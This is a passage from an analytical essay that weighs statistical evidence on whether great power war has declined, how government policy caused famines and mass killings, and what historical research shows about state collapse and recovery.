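In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) found that the evidence for a decline depends on whether war size is measured in absolute deaths or deaths per person. For each year from 1859 to 1970, he estimated the probability that wars of a given size made up a smaller share of all wars after that year than before it. Averaged across war sizes, this probability never exceeded 0.37 when he used absolute deaths. When he used deaths per person, it stayed above 0.66, his threshold for calling a decline "likely", for every year from 1940 on, and peaked in 1947.

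Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population because, he argues, this assumes that doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent. World population grew about sixfold between 1823 and 2003, so if wars had stayed the same size, deaths per person would have fallen by more than 80% without any change in how states behave.

But the per-person figure is still the right one for asking how likely a war is to kill 1% of humanity. If wars stay the same size while the population grows, that danger falls. The fall would not show that governments have become more reluctant to fight.

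#### Which wars are on the list

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel argue in *After the Hemoclysm* that the Correlates of War list makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful. Before 1920, the list recognises a state only if Britain and France had diplomatic missions there. It therefore includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, and it shows China at peace until 1884, although Britain had fought China in the Opium Wars decades earlier. The interstate list also leaves out the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars, and it misses the Napoleonic Wars because it begins after 1815.

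Spagat and colleagues instead use Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. It includes wars in which armed forces fought each other directly and at least 500 people died in battle, whether or not the two sides were recognised states. Most of the additional wars took place in the nineteenth century. With these included, the rate of new wars drops sharply after 1950. The drop remains when they look only at wars above the median size, and becomes clearer when they measure deaths relative to population.

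This weakens the comparison between the long peace and the nineteenth century. If Clauset's list is missing many early wars, large wars before 1914 were more frequent than its average of one every 10.1 years, and the calm after 1939 was more unusual than it appears. However, Project Mars covers only conventional wars and ends in 2011, before the recent rise in fighting. It also begins in 1800, so its earlier period includes the Napoleonic Wars, which makes a later decline easier to find than in data that begin in 1823.

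All of these lists count only battle deaths. The Taiping Rebellion killed about 20 million people, but the Correlates of War data list about 111,000 battle deaths for its second phase and no figure for the first. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that battle deaths have fallen partly because better medical care saves many wounded soldiers who would once have died. Spagat and colleagues accept this but regard it as one of the reasons war has become less deadly. That seems right for estimating how many people a war would kill, but not for judging how readily states fight.

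Project Mars provides the strongest available evidence that wars begin less often than they did, but weaker evidence about how far they escalate. Clauset and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller each fitted power laws to the wars before and after 1945 and could not reject the hypothesis that the slope was the same in both periods. If wars now start half as often but escalate as readily as before, Clauset's estimate of a 43% chance per century of a war the size of the Second World War falls to about 25%.

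### Braumoeller's case for constant risk

Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* gives the fullest defence of the view that the risk has stayed constant. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) sets out his argument. He measured war in several ways and found no long-term decline in any of them. The only improvement he found came at the end of the Cold War, when new conflicts became less frequent.

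He was more concerned about escalation. He calculated that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the countries fighting it as the First World War was. At 50 wars per century, the chance of at least one such war is 64%. He measures devastation relative to the populations of the countries at war, so a small war can rank very high. The two most intense wars in his data both involved Paraguay. He puts the chance of a war whose battle deaths exceed 1% of humanity much lower, at 13% per century.

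Braumoeller argues that wars escalate because leaders do not like to lose. Each decision to send more troops or bring in an ally can look reasonable and reversible at the time, but together these decisions can produce a catastrophe that nobody intended. On this view, the world wars had the same kinds of causes as other wars but kept growing.

The weak point is the assumption that the sizes of all wars follow the same distribution. A war between Belize and Guatemala cannot grow as large as one between China and India, and most of the risk of a very large war comes from a few pairs of countries. Only about two of the roughly 50 wars per century have been great power wars, so the statistics for all wars would barely change even if great power wars had become much rarer. Braumoeller's failure to find a trend across all wars is therefore weak evidence about whether great power wars have become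 less frequent.

### Pinker's case for decline

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker based his case that war has declined mainly on the long peace and on a more tentative "new peace" after 1989. According to Spagat and colleagues, he accepted that war sizes have a heavy tail and wrote that extreme values (here, huge wars) are "extremely unlikely but not astronomically unlikely". He and Braumoeller disagree about whether the chance of such a war has fallen.

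In an exchange with Cirillo and Taleb, Pinker and Spagat objected that a test across two thousand years cannot show that nothing changed in 1945, because that would require comparing the periods immediately before and after. They also pointed to changes in how states behave that death tolls do not capture. If there are good reasons to expect fewer wars, less statistical evidence is needed to believe in a decline.

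Nuclear deterrence is the reason that applies most directly to the great powers. Two states that can destroy each other have more to lose from a war than either could gain. Most international relations scholars think that nuclear weapons greatly reduce the chance of war between states that have them. They do not eliminate it, since India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999. Nuclear-armed states also still have crises and lesser clashes with each other.

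Trade makes war more expensive for both sides. In a 2003 study, the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that the growth of trade between the United States and China had cut the chance of conflict between them by 27%. An effect of this size cannot by itself explain the long peace. If the chance of a great power war were 2% a year, a 27% cut would raise the chance of 77 years without one from 21% to 32%. Trade was also at a record high just before the First World War.

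One of the best-supported findings in the study of war is that democracies rarely fight each other. This helps explain peace in Western Europe, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought, and it is no reason to worry less about war with China or Russia today.

Spagat and colleagues add a historical explanation for a change around 1950. Before the Korean War, American planners assumed that any war between the great powers would be fought without restraint, and had hardly considered a limited one. In Korea, each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country, failed with enormous losses, and settled for the old division. American and Soviet leaders learned that they could fight for limited aims and that trying to overturn the status quo was dangerous. This explanation fits the statistical date well, although historians proposed it knowing that no world war had followed.

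These causes may not last. Alliances can break up, democracies can become autocracies, and countries can cut their economic ties. Clauset adds that a cause of peace can undermine itself, for example if deeper trade provokes a nationalist reaction. Braumoeller thought that international orders such as the Western alliance keep peace among their members but make war with rival orders more likely. Even if such conditions have made war less frequent, the low rate of the past 80 years would not be a reliable estimate for the next 80.

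### Combining the two hypotheses

Stephen Clare, a researcher who studies great power war, gave a probability to both the hypothesis of constant risk and the hypothesis of lasting peace, then adjusted those probabilities based on how long the peace had lasted.

Before the twentieth century, great power wars occurred about twice a century, which suggests a yearly chance of 2%. If that chance never changed, the probability of no such war in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 is 0.98^77, or 21%. To represent the hypothesis of a lasting peace, Clare assumed the yearly chance had fallen by 80%, to 0.4%. The probability of 77 years without a great power war is then 73%.

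Setting aside the length of the peace, Clare put 65% on constant risk, because it fits earlier history and because the world still consists of separate states with no government above them. He put the other 35% on lasting peace. Then he updated:

- constant risk: 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.14
- lasting peace: 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.26

Constant risk accounts for 0.14 of the total of 0.40, so its probability is about 35%, which leaves 65% for lasting peace. Constant risk was the more likely of the two before taking into account the 77 years without a great power war. Over the next 77 years, to 2100, the chance of at least one great power war is 79% under constant risk and 27% under lasting peace. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives an overall chance of 45%.

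The choice of starting probability changes the answer less than one might expect.

| Initial probability of constant risk | After 77 quiet years | Chance of great power war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 35% |
| 65% | 35% | 45% |
| 80% | 53% | 55% |

The result depends more on the assumed 80% drop. The same calculation gives 65% by 2100 if a lasting peace means only a 50% drop, and 29% if it means a 95% drop. There is very little evidence about the size of the drop, so 45% is best read as the middle of a wide range.

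Clare's starting date is also questionable, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea until 1953, and he himself counts that as a great power war. Starting from 1953 leaves 69 years without such a war, but this raises the final figure only to 46%. A harder problem is that he chose his initial probabilities knowing how long the peace had lasted, and explanations of the peace seem more convincing to people who know that it happened. He tried to ignore this knowledge, but admits that doing so is difficult.

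Clare put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War this century at around 10%, lower than his estimate for a great power war of any size. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety reviewed his estimates. They gave a lower chance than he did of a great power war, 23.5%, but a higher chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War, 25%. The forecasters' two figures are inconsistent unless a war on that scale could happen without great powers fighting each other, and they were unsure whether the question allowed for that.

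Clare later estimated a 30–40% chance of direct war between great powers before 2050, and a 10% chance of one that could reasonably be called World War III. This is noticeably more near-term risk than in his earlier model, which implies only about a 23% chance of great power war over 30 years, though he did not regard the change as a major revision. For the newer estimate, he also considered forecasts and specific disputes between countries, which a historical base rate leaves out.

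### What the latest conflict counts can show

The statistical studies of war sizes use data that end between 2003 and 2011, and conflict has increased since. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year since its records begin in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026). Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Thirteen caused at least 1,000 battle deaths during the year, the most since 1992.

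UCDP recorded about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025. Roughly 153,000 people died in battles in conflicts involving states, 94,700 of them in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians, mostly in Sudan, where the paramilitaries who captured the city of El Fasher massacred its residents. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels caused the remaining 14,500.

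*Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026), a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), analyses the same data. It finds that conflicts involving states caused more battle deaths in the past five years than in the twenty years before them, and that every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year since the Cold War.

Yearly changes are much less reliable. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses different definitions, and its figures for 2025 move in the opposite direction (*Global trends in armed conflict*, 2026).

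| Count | Conflicts between states, 2025 | Deaths, 2024 | Deaths, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCDP data, reported by PRIO | 8 | 188,000 | 245,000 | +30% |
| SIPRI | 6 | 249,000 | 238,000 | −4% |

The counts also change after publication. *Organized violence 1989–2024* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) first reported almost 160,000 deaths for 2024, but PRIO now gives 188,000. The totals can swing widely when a single war ends. *Organized Violence 1989–2023* (Davies, Engström and colleagues) reported a fall from 310,000 deaths in 2022 to 154,000 in 2023.

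The new figures weaken the broad claim that war of every kind is fading. Clauset's most optimistic scenario, in which no large war between states began after 2003, has also proved wrong, because Russia's war in Ukraine has far exceeded his threshold of 26,625 battle deaths. But the figures do not rule out a decline that began around 1950, since a few violent years can occur even if the long-run rate has fallen, just as a few quiet decades can occur when it hasn't changed.

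The total is also small by the standards of the twentieth century. About 245,000 deaths in a year is 3 per 100,000 people, compared with Karnofsky's twentieth-century average of 81, which includes famines caused by governments. At the 2025 rate, organised violence would take more than 300 years to kill 1% of humanity. Almost all of the risk of violence killing that many people comes from the possibility of a war unlike any now being fought.

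The counts can track the number of conflicts that might escalate. More conflicts between states mean more opportunities for one to grow into a very large war, particularly where great powers or their allies are involved. SIPRI's list for 2025 includes Russia and North Korea against Ukraine, India against Pakistan, and Israel and the United States against Iran. According to Rustad, the fighting between the United States and Iran continued in 2026. None of the listed conflicts was fought directly between two great powers, so the part of the long peace that matters most for very large wars had not ended by then.

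## How governments cause famine and mass killing

Counts of war deaths leave out some of the largest social catastrophes of the twentieth century. By most estimates, the Chinese famine of 1959–1961 killed more people than the First World War, although China was at peace and its government used no new weapon.

### Why people starved where food was plentiful

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of the death toll that range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Almost all of the dead lived in the countryside.

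By the late 1950s, the Chinese government controlled the production, distribution and consumption of food. It had banned private grain storage and private markets, and it stopped peasants from moving away. Villagers ate in communal kitchens. Each autumn, officials collected grain from communal depots to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. A family facing a shortage therefore had no stored grain, nowhere to buy food and no legal way to leave, so its survival depended on the government noticing the shortage and sending help.

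In 1959, China's food production per person fell by about 15%. Bad weather was partly to blame, as was the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise quickly, which took workers away from farming. Yet officials took a larger share of the harvest than the year before. Villages ran out of stored food early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

Official reports during the campaign overstated the grain harvest, which contributed to this. The central government later claimed that local leaders had misled it about how much grain there was to collect. That account suited the government because it had set the policy and rewarded enthusiasm for it. One study cited by Meng and colleagues attributes about 16% of the deaths to politically radical provincial leaders who collected more grain.

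Overcollection alone doesn't explain the famine. Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state took its share in 1959, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed an average of 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy children. To push the rural average below the survival level, the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest, several times the share it reported. People must have starved because the remaining food was distributed very unevenly.

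Oddly, death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person, but only during the famine. False production figures could have created this pattern, but it remained when the researchers reconstructed each province's harvest from its weather, land and population. It also remained when they used the 1990 census to see how many people born just before or during the famine had survived in each county.

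They argue that this happened because the state fixed each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from fertile regions. When the harvest failed, the quota stayed the same. The table shows the effect on two imaginary regions, in units of which a person needs 100 for heavy labour and 43 to survive.

| Per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
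| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota | 100 | 20 |
| Food the plan leaves | 100 | 100 |
| Harvest after a 30% fall | 140 | 84 |
| Food actually left | 40 | 64 |

The fertile region grows far more food but ends up below the survival level, while the poor region stays above it. The harvest in this example falls by twice the national average for 1959. A smaller fall could have the same result if officials had set the quota using an inflated forecast.

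Meng and colleagues calculate that rigid quotas account for 32–43% of the deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes. This is a rough estimate from 19 provinces, but it shows how a government could starve millions of people without intending to, by collecting what it had planned to collect.

The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when many of the victims were already dead. It ended the famine in 1961 by importing grain and by sending large amounts to the countryside, which used up 30 million tons of reserves. Those reserves were enough to keep about 360 million people alive for a year at the study's survival ration.

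### The Soviet famine of 1932–1933

The Soviet government also took grain from collective farms to pay for industry, and about seven million people died after the poor harvests of 1931 and 1932. In *Stalin's Famine*, the economist Natalya Naumenko notes that Ukraine had about 20% of the Soviet population but at least 40% of the deaths.

Historians disagree about why the famine of 1932-33 killed so many people in Ukraine. Some argue that Stalin used hunger to break Ukrainian resistance. Others argue that Ukraine suffered most because it was a grain region with bad weather, and point out that nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve it. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) tests these explanations with province-level records from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus.

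A study of the Soviet famine of 1932–33 found that Ukraine's 1932 harvest was large enough to feed Ukraine. Among provinces that produced the same amount of grain, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths, and the state took more of their grain. Deaths were also linked to Ukrainian population in Russia and Belarus. Once the study accounted for ethnicity, the size of the harvest did not predict deaths. It estimates that the death toll in the three republics would have been 77% lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else.

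This is good evidence that the policy discriminated against Ukrainians, though not that Stalin planned the famine from the start. In China, deaths did not follow ethnic lines, and the victims included the peasants who were the Communist Party's main supporters. Similar systems of grain collection therefore killed millions whether or not the government targeted a particular group.

### Do democracies prevent famine?

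The economist Amartya Sen argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Sen (1999) explains in *Democracy as a Universal Value* that famines are easy to prevent if a government tries. The victims are mostly poor people who can't afford food, so the government can save them by providing paid work. A free press makes the shortage known, and elections give leaders a reason to act. On OUPblog, Sen acknowledges that famines usually threaten less than 10% of the population, too few to decide most elections, but he argues that public debate can make other voters care about the victims.

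Sen's main evidence is the contrast between India and China. India had famines under British rule until 1943, but no large ones after it became a democracy. China was doing better economically in many ways, but its government kept a disastrous policy for three years, with no opposition party or free press to challenge it.

Critics have offered several counterexamples. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) describes the 1966–1967 drought in the Indian state of Bihar. One survey found that food intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200, and the authorities declared a famine. The recorded death rate rose from a normal level of about 10 per thousand to 13.9. In a state of roughly 50 million people, that would be about 200,000 extra deaths, though the records are unreliable.

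Sudan is a harder case for Sen. It had competitive elections and a free press when a severe famine struck the south in 1986–1989. Southerners had few seats in the national assembly, and the press largely ignored them. Sen could reply that Sudan's democracy was not functioning properly, but his claim predicts less with each case he excludes on those grounds. The example suggests that elections protect a group only if those in power, or the voters they depend on, care what happens to that group.

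Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) cites Kenya, which had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy. This is consistent with Sen's claim that democracy is enough to prevent famine, since other things could prevent it too. Nigeria's press, for example, helped draw aid to the drought-stricken north in 1973, though the country was not a democracy.

The effect of democracy is hard to separate from that of the economic system. Meng and colleagues estimate that more than 60% of the people who died in twentieth-century famines lived in non-market economies, and none of their three main examples (China, the Soviet Union and North Korea) was a democracy. But British India had markets and famines. Sen's claim holds up well for famines that kill millions, since the proposed exceptions are much smaller. Bihar's toll would be about a hundredth of the lowest estimate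 for China.

### Rummel's totals

Rudolph Rummel tried to count everyone governments murdered in the twentieth century. He called these killings "democide". The term covers genocide, the killing of political opponents, and deaths in labour camps and in famines that a government deliberately caused or allowed. It excludes soldiers killed in battle.

Rummel's total for the century was 174 million until he revised it to 262 million. On his web page *20th Century Democide*, he added 38 million for Mao's famine, which he had previously counted as zero, and 50 million for deaths under colonial rule. Marginal Revolution's *Democide* (2005) quotes a message in which he credited Jung Chang's memoir *Wild Swans*, and the biography of Mao that she wrote with Jon Halliday, with convincing him that Mao's government had let people starve intentionally. His total therefore depends heavily on judgements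 about intent, as well as on the number of dead.

Rummel's numbers also have problems. The political scientist Barbara Harff wrote in a 1996 review that he almost always chose figures close to the highest guesses. She later took a kinder view, noting that he reported a range of estimates and that few perpetrators keep accurate counts.

In *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, Dulić (2004) checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia against demographic research and found them much too high. Many of Rummel's sources were hearsay or claims by highly biased writers. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would cancel out, an assumption that also weakens the medians for medieval conquerors. Rummel replied, but Dulić argued that he had avoided the central criticism of his sources. The error for one country doesn't show how far off the world total is, but Rummel used the same method everywhere.

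Rummel concluded that unchecked power causes mass killing, while Harff considers it a condition that permits mass killing but not the root cause. Saudi Arabia is among the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its security forces killed 13,000 to 30,000 suspected supporters of a rebel movement in 1989–1990.

### Predicting where mass killing will begin

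Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, asked why some civil wars and collapsing governments lead to mass murder while most do not. She counts sustained campaigns by a government, or by a rival authority in a civil war, that aim to destroy an ethnic, religious or political group in whole or in part, however many people die. All but one of the 37 cases she lists from 1955 to 2001 happened during or just after political upheaval, so she compared 35 upheavals that led to such a campaign with 91 that did not.

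Six factors distinguished them. The odds ratio in the table shows how much each factor multiplies the odds that a campaign begins, which are the chance that it begins divided by the chance that it does not.

| Risk factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.5 |
| Earlier genocide or political mass murder | 3.4 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 |
| Rulers from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
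| Ideology that justifies excluding a group | 2.6 |
| More upheaval in the past 15 years | 1.7 |

A country in crisis with none of these factors has a 2.8% chance of mass murder beginning the next year, or odds of about 1 to 35. Autocracy alone raises the chance to about 9%. All six factors together multiply the odds by about 340, to nearly 10 to 1, which gives Harff's figure of 90% (uncertainty range 66% to 98%).

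The model correctly classified 74% of the past cases, but these were the same cases she had used to build it. It missed Chile in 1973 and Bosnia in 1992. It also does not predict which stable countries will fall into crisis.

The Early Warning Project, run by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, forecasts new mass killings, including in stable countries. Its *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) defines a mass killing as deliberate actions by armed groups that kill at least 1,000 civilians of a targeted group in one country within 12 months. About 1% of countries have a new mass killing in a given year, which amounts to one or two worldwide.

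Its model uses about 30 variables. The strongest predictors include a history of mass killing, a large population, high infant mortality and ethnic diversity. But Harff found that diversity made no difference unless a minority held power. The two results are compatible, because diversity could make a crisis more likely without making mass murder more likely once the crisis has begun.

The project tested the model by generating forecasts for past years, starting in 1994, and published the results in *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* (2020). Of 33 new mass killings, 21 (64%) began in the 30 countries it ranked at highest risk. A random list of 30 countries would have caught about 19%. The model is much worse at identifying exactly where and when a killing will begin. Issuing a warning for every country with a risk of 4% or more catches 71% of the new killings but produces about 20 false alarms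 for each one.

Even a very high risk ranking means a fairly low probability of mass killing. In the December 2025 assessment, India ranked fourth of 168 countries and first among those without a mass killing under way. The estimated chance of one starting there by the end of 2026 was 7.5%, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*.

These models say little about catastrophes that kill 1% of humanity, which is about 80,000 times the project's threshold.

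### Famines and mass killings since 1960

No later famine has killed nearly as many people as China's. Meng and colleagues cite an estimate that the North Korean famine of the 1990s killed 2–3 million people, about a tenth of the country's population, but they warn that there are few reliable accounts of it.

Mass killings followed a different trend. The table below groups Harff's cases by the decade they began and uses the midpoint of each range of estimated deaths.

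| Start of the killing | Cases | Deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1959 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 1960s | 8 | 2.1 |
| 1970s | 14 | 7.6 |
| 1980s | 9 | 2.7 |
| 1990s | 4 | 1.0 |

The 1970s were the worst decade because of the killings in Cambodia, East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) and Afghanistan. Some killings continued long after the decade in which they began, and the estimates are rough. Harff later lowered her figure for Cambodia, 2.7 million in the table, after a demographic study suggested 1.2–1.3 million. But such errors are too small to explain the fall after the 1970s. By the end of 2001, campaigns of this kind continued only in Sudan and Angola.

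The decline has not lasted. The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 to 2022 killed more than 600,000 people in total, according to the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025). Akinwotu (2026) reports in *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* that the 2025 massacres in the Sudanese city of El Fasher raised deliberate killing of civilians in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

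On 19 February 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that captured El Fasher, had committed genocide against non-Arab communities in and around the city. It also found war crimes and crimes against humanity (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *Atrocity Alert No. 471*, 2026). The finding is not a court verdict, but the United States sanctioned three of the group's commanders the same day, after similar steps by Britain and the European Union (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Specter of Genocide Returns to Darfur*). In October 2026, tens of thousands of people were still missing and the group still held the city (GZERO Media, *One year since the El Fasher massacre*, 2026).

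Help for people at risk of starvation has also shrunk. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, said that humanitarian funding worldwide had fallen by 50% in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Sudan tops global humanitarian crisis watchlist for third year* (2025). The committee put Sudan first on its list of worsening humanitarian crises for 2026, ahead of the occupied Palestinian territories and South Sudan.

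### Have the causes of the largest cases gone?

Most of the largest famines caused by policy in the past three centuries happened under colonial rule or central planning. The colonial empires have gone, and few governments still control nearly all of a country's food. China kept its procurement system after 1961 but cut the share of grain it took from almost 30% of production in 1960 to about 10% by 1965, and it began importing grain. Production per person later fell by 5–10% several times without causing a famine, even though China had not become a democracy.

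But governments do not always learn from such disasters. Grain seizures during the Russian civil war contributed to a famine in 1921 that killed about five million people. Lenin then allowed peasants to sell their crops again, but Stalin reversed this within a decade, and a larger famine followed. The risk of a famine on China's scale caused by government policy is probably much lower now, but a government with enough power over farmers could raise it again.

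There is less reason to think the causes of deliberate mass killing have gone. Harff attributes the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, to governments trying to remake society to fit an ideology. Such movements have rarely taken power in large countries, but autocracy, political upheaval and ideologies of exclusion still exist. As with the long peace, several decades without mass killing on the scale of Stalin's or Hitler's could be luck.

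A government would also need to rule a very large population to kill 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within its own borders. The Khmer Rouge killed about 18% of Cambodians by Harff's lower estimate. At that rate, 80 million deaths would require a country of about 450 million people, and only India and China are that large. China's famine killed between 2.5% and 7% of its population, which in a country of 1.4 billion would mean 35 to 95 million deaths. The risk of a catastrophe this large therefore depends much more on how those two countries are governed than on how often mass killings begin around the world.

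## How states break down, whether societies recover, and how long tyranny lasts

Some of the deadliest events in Chinese history happened when a central government lost control of the country, as in the fall of the Xin dynasty, the An Lushan rebellion and the fall of the Ming. As many people can die when a state is too weak to keep order as when a strong state seizes the harvest. Whether states break down also affects the risk of existential catastrophe, because humanity could lose its future if it never recovered from a collapse or if a tyranny lasted forever.

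### Falling returns to complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They add officials, soldiers, specialists and public works, which taxpayers have to fund. The early additions bring large benefits because people try the cheapest solutions first, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually taxpayers support a large state that does little more for them than a smaller one did and has nothing in reserve for a bad harvest or an invasion. Breaking up into smaller units can then leave many people better off.

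Rome is Tainter's best-known example. Plunder paid for its early conquests. Once it had taken its richest neighbours, it had to pay for garrisons and administrators out of ordinary taxes, and emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins.

The main objection is that nobody can measure the return on complexity directly, so historians are tempted to infer from a society's collapse that its returns had fallen. This makes the theory hard to refute.

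### Misery, rival elites and weak state finances

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, developed a theory first proposed by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), which Turchin co-wrote, describes how it works. People with wealth and power use them to gain more, for instance by lobbying for lower taxes on what they own. Living standards for the majority then fall behind. As the gap widens, a place in the elite becomes more valuable, so more people compete for a limited number of top positions. The competitors weaken the state as they fight over it, so it can do less to relieve these pressures.

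Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, give the formula that combines these pressures in a single index:

political stress = mass mobilisation × elite mobilisation × fiscal distress

- Mass mobilisation is (1/w) × (share of people in cities) × (share aged 20 to 29), where w is the typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person.
- Elite mobilisation is (1/ε) × (e/s), where ε is average elite income divided by GDP per person, e is the elite's share of the population, and s is the number of government jobs per person.
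- Fiscal distress is (national debt / GDP) × (share of people who distrust the government).

Because the three parts multiply, doubling each of them raises the index eightfold, while a value near zero for any one keeps the index low even if the other two are high. The size of the elite matters most. The model assumes that elites divide whatever workers do not receive, so ε = (1 - λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population in the labour force. Substituting this into the second part, elite mobilisation, gives e² / (s(1 - λw)), so doubling the elite's share of the population quadruples elite mobilisation.

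The same expression explains why trouble can come decades after wages begin to lag. A fall in w reduces rivalry at first because it leaves more for the same number of elites. But the larger surplus also draws more people into the elite. In the model, the rate at which this happens is proportional to (w₀ - w)/w, where w₀ is the wage at which the elite's share stays constant. Rivalry rises once e has grown enough to outweigh the extra surplus.

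Turchin places this process within cycles of two to three centuries, and the main objection is to these cycles. If they determined when states end, most states should end in a major crisis. *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) finds no such pattern in a database of past crises that Turchin helped to build. Some states lasted long after severe crises, and others ended after minor ones.

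### Kemp's account of domination

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, blames it on domination in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). His "Goliaths" are societies in which a few people rule the rest by the threat of force. They arose where rulers could easily seize stored grain, keep the best weapons for themselves, and govern people who had nowhere else to go. Elites then took more and more from the population and the land. This led to corruption, infighting, poor health and overexpansion, which left societies too weak to withstand a drought, epidemic or invasion.

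Much of this resembles Turchin's theory, but Kemp puts more weight on who benefited from the state. An article by Kemp and colleagues, quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), cites a calculation that wealth in the late western Roman Empire was about three-quarters as unequal as it could have been. The end of the state might improve life for people near the bottom of such a society.

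Most premodern states were unequal and extracted resources from their subjects, so inequality alone can't explain why one state lasted 30 years and another 500. Testing Kemp's account would require measurements of inequality over time, both in states that fell and in states that survived similar shocks. Few such measurements exist for the ancient world.

### Do states become more fragile with age?

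If extraction and costly institutions accumulate, old states should be more likely to end than young ones. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, including Kemp, tested this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. One dataset covered 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and the other covered 291 political units from Seshat, a database of past societies.

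In both sets, the risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then stayed roughly level. As humans age, by contrast, their risk of dying doubles every six to seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

The study does not identify a cause. Scheffer suspects that older states recover more slowly from shocks. One of his examples, described in *Resilience*, is the Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States, which went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 and took longer to recover each time. Such examples do not prove his idea, as Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) acknowledges, and most premodern states left too little data for a similar test.

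Other studies find that the risk of ending does not change with age. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 empires, which found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also finds a constant risk, and cites a 2023 study by Anders Sandberg with the same result. Arbesman's sample may have been too small to reveal a moderate rise in risk. The other two studies concern civilisations, which can outlive many states, as China's did.

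The larger sample does not settle whether the risk rises with a state's age, because gaps in the historical record could produce the same pattern. A state that lasted ten years had less time to leave inscriptions, coins or a mention in a chronicle than one that lasted two centuries. If historians have missed many short-lived states, young states would look safer than they were, and the risk would seem to rise with age even if it was constant.

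The choice of cases raises similar doubts. Kemp's team left out 30 entries because experts disagreed about their dates or about whether they were states at all. The excluded entries included the Maya and the Indus Valley civilisation, whose collapses are among the most famous in history.

More importantly for estimating catastrophes, most entries do not distinguish a collapse from a change of government. Rome's move from republic to empire can count as the end of a state, and so can a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the data, also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. This version still includes conquests that killed few people.

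The often-quoted state lifespan of about 200 years corresponds to an average risk of ending of about 0.5% a year for each state. With nearly 200 countries, that would mean roughly one ending a year. This is not a base rate for catastrophe, because a typical ending might look like Czechoslovakia's peaceful division at the end of 1992. Scheffer himself doubts that premodern lifespans apply today, since modern technology and economic cooperation may stabilise states.

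### How past crises ended

The CrisisDB database gives a better picture of what happens to states in trouble. Its creators, who include Daniel Hoyer and Turchin, define a crisis as a period in which unrest or institutional failure seems to be rising compared with about 50 years earlier. This definition covers crises that had little effect as well as famous disasters. According to FJehn, the team collected 250 cases from historians and published work, and analysed the 168 with enough information. The cases date from the Bronze Age to the early twentieth century.

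| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Median length of a crisis | 22 years |
| Crises that included a civil war | About 50% |
| Crises that ended in some kind of collapse | About 5% |
| Reform after a crisis with a revolution | 65% |
| Reform after a crisis without a revolution | 23% |

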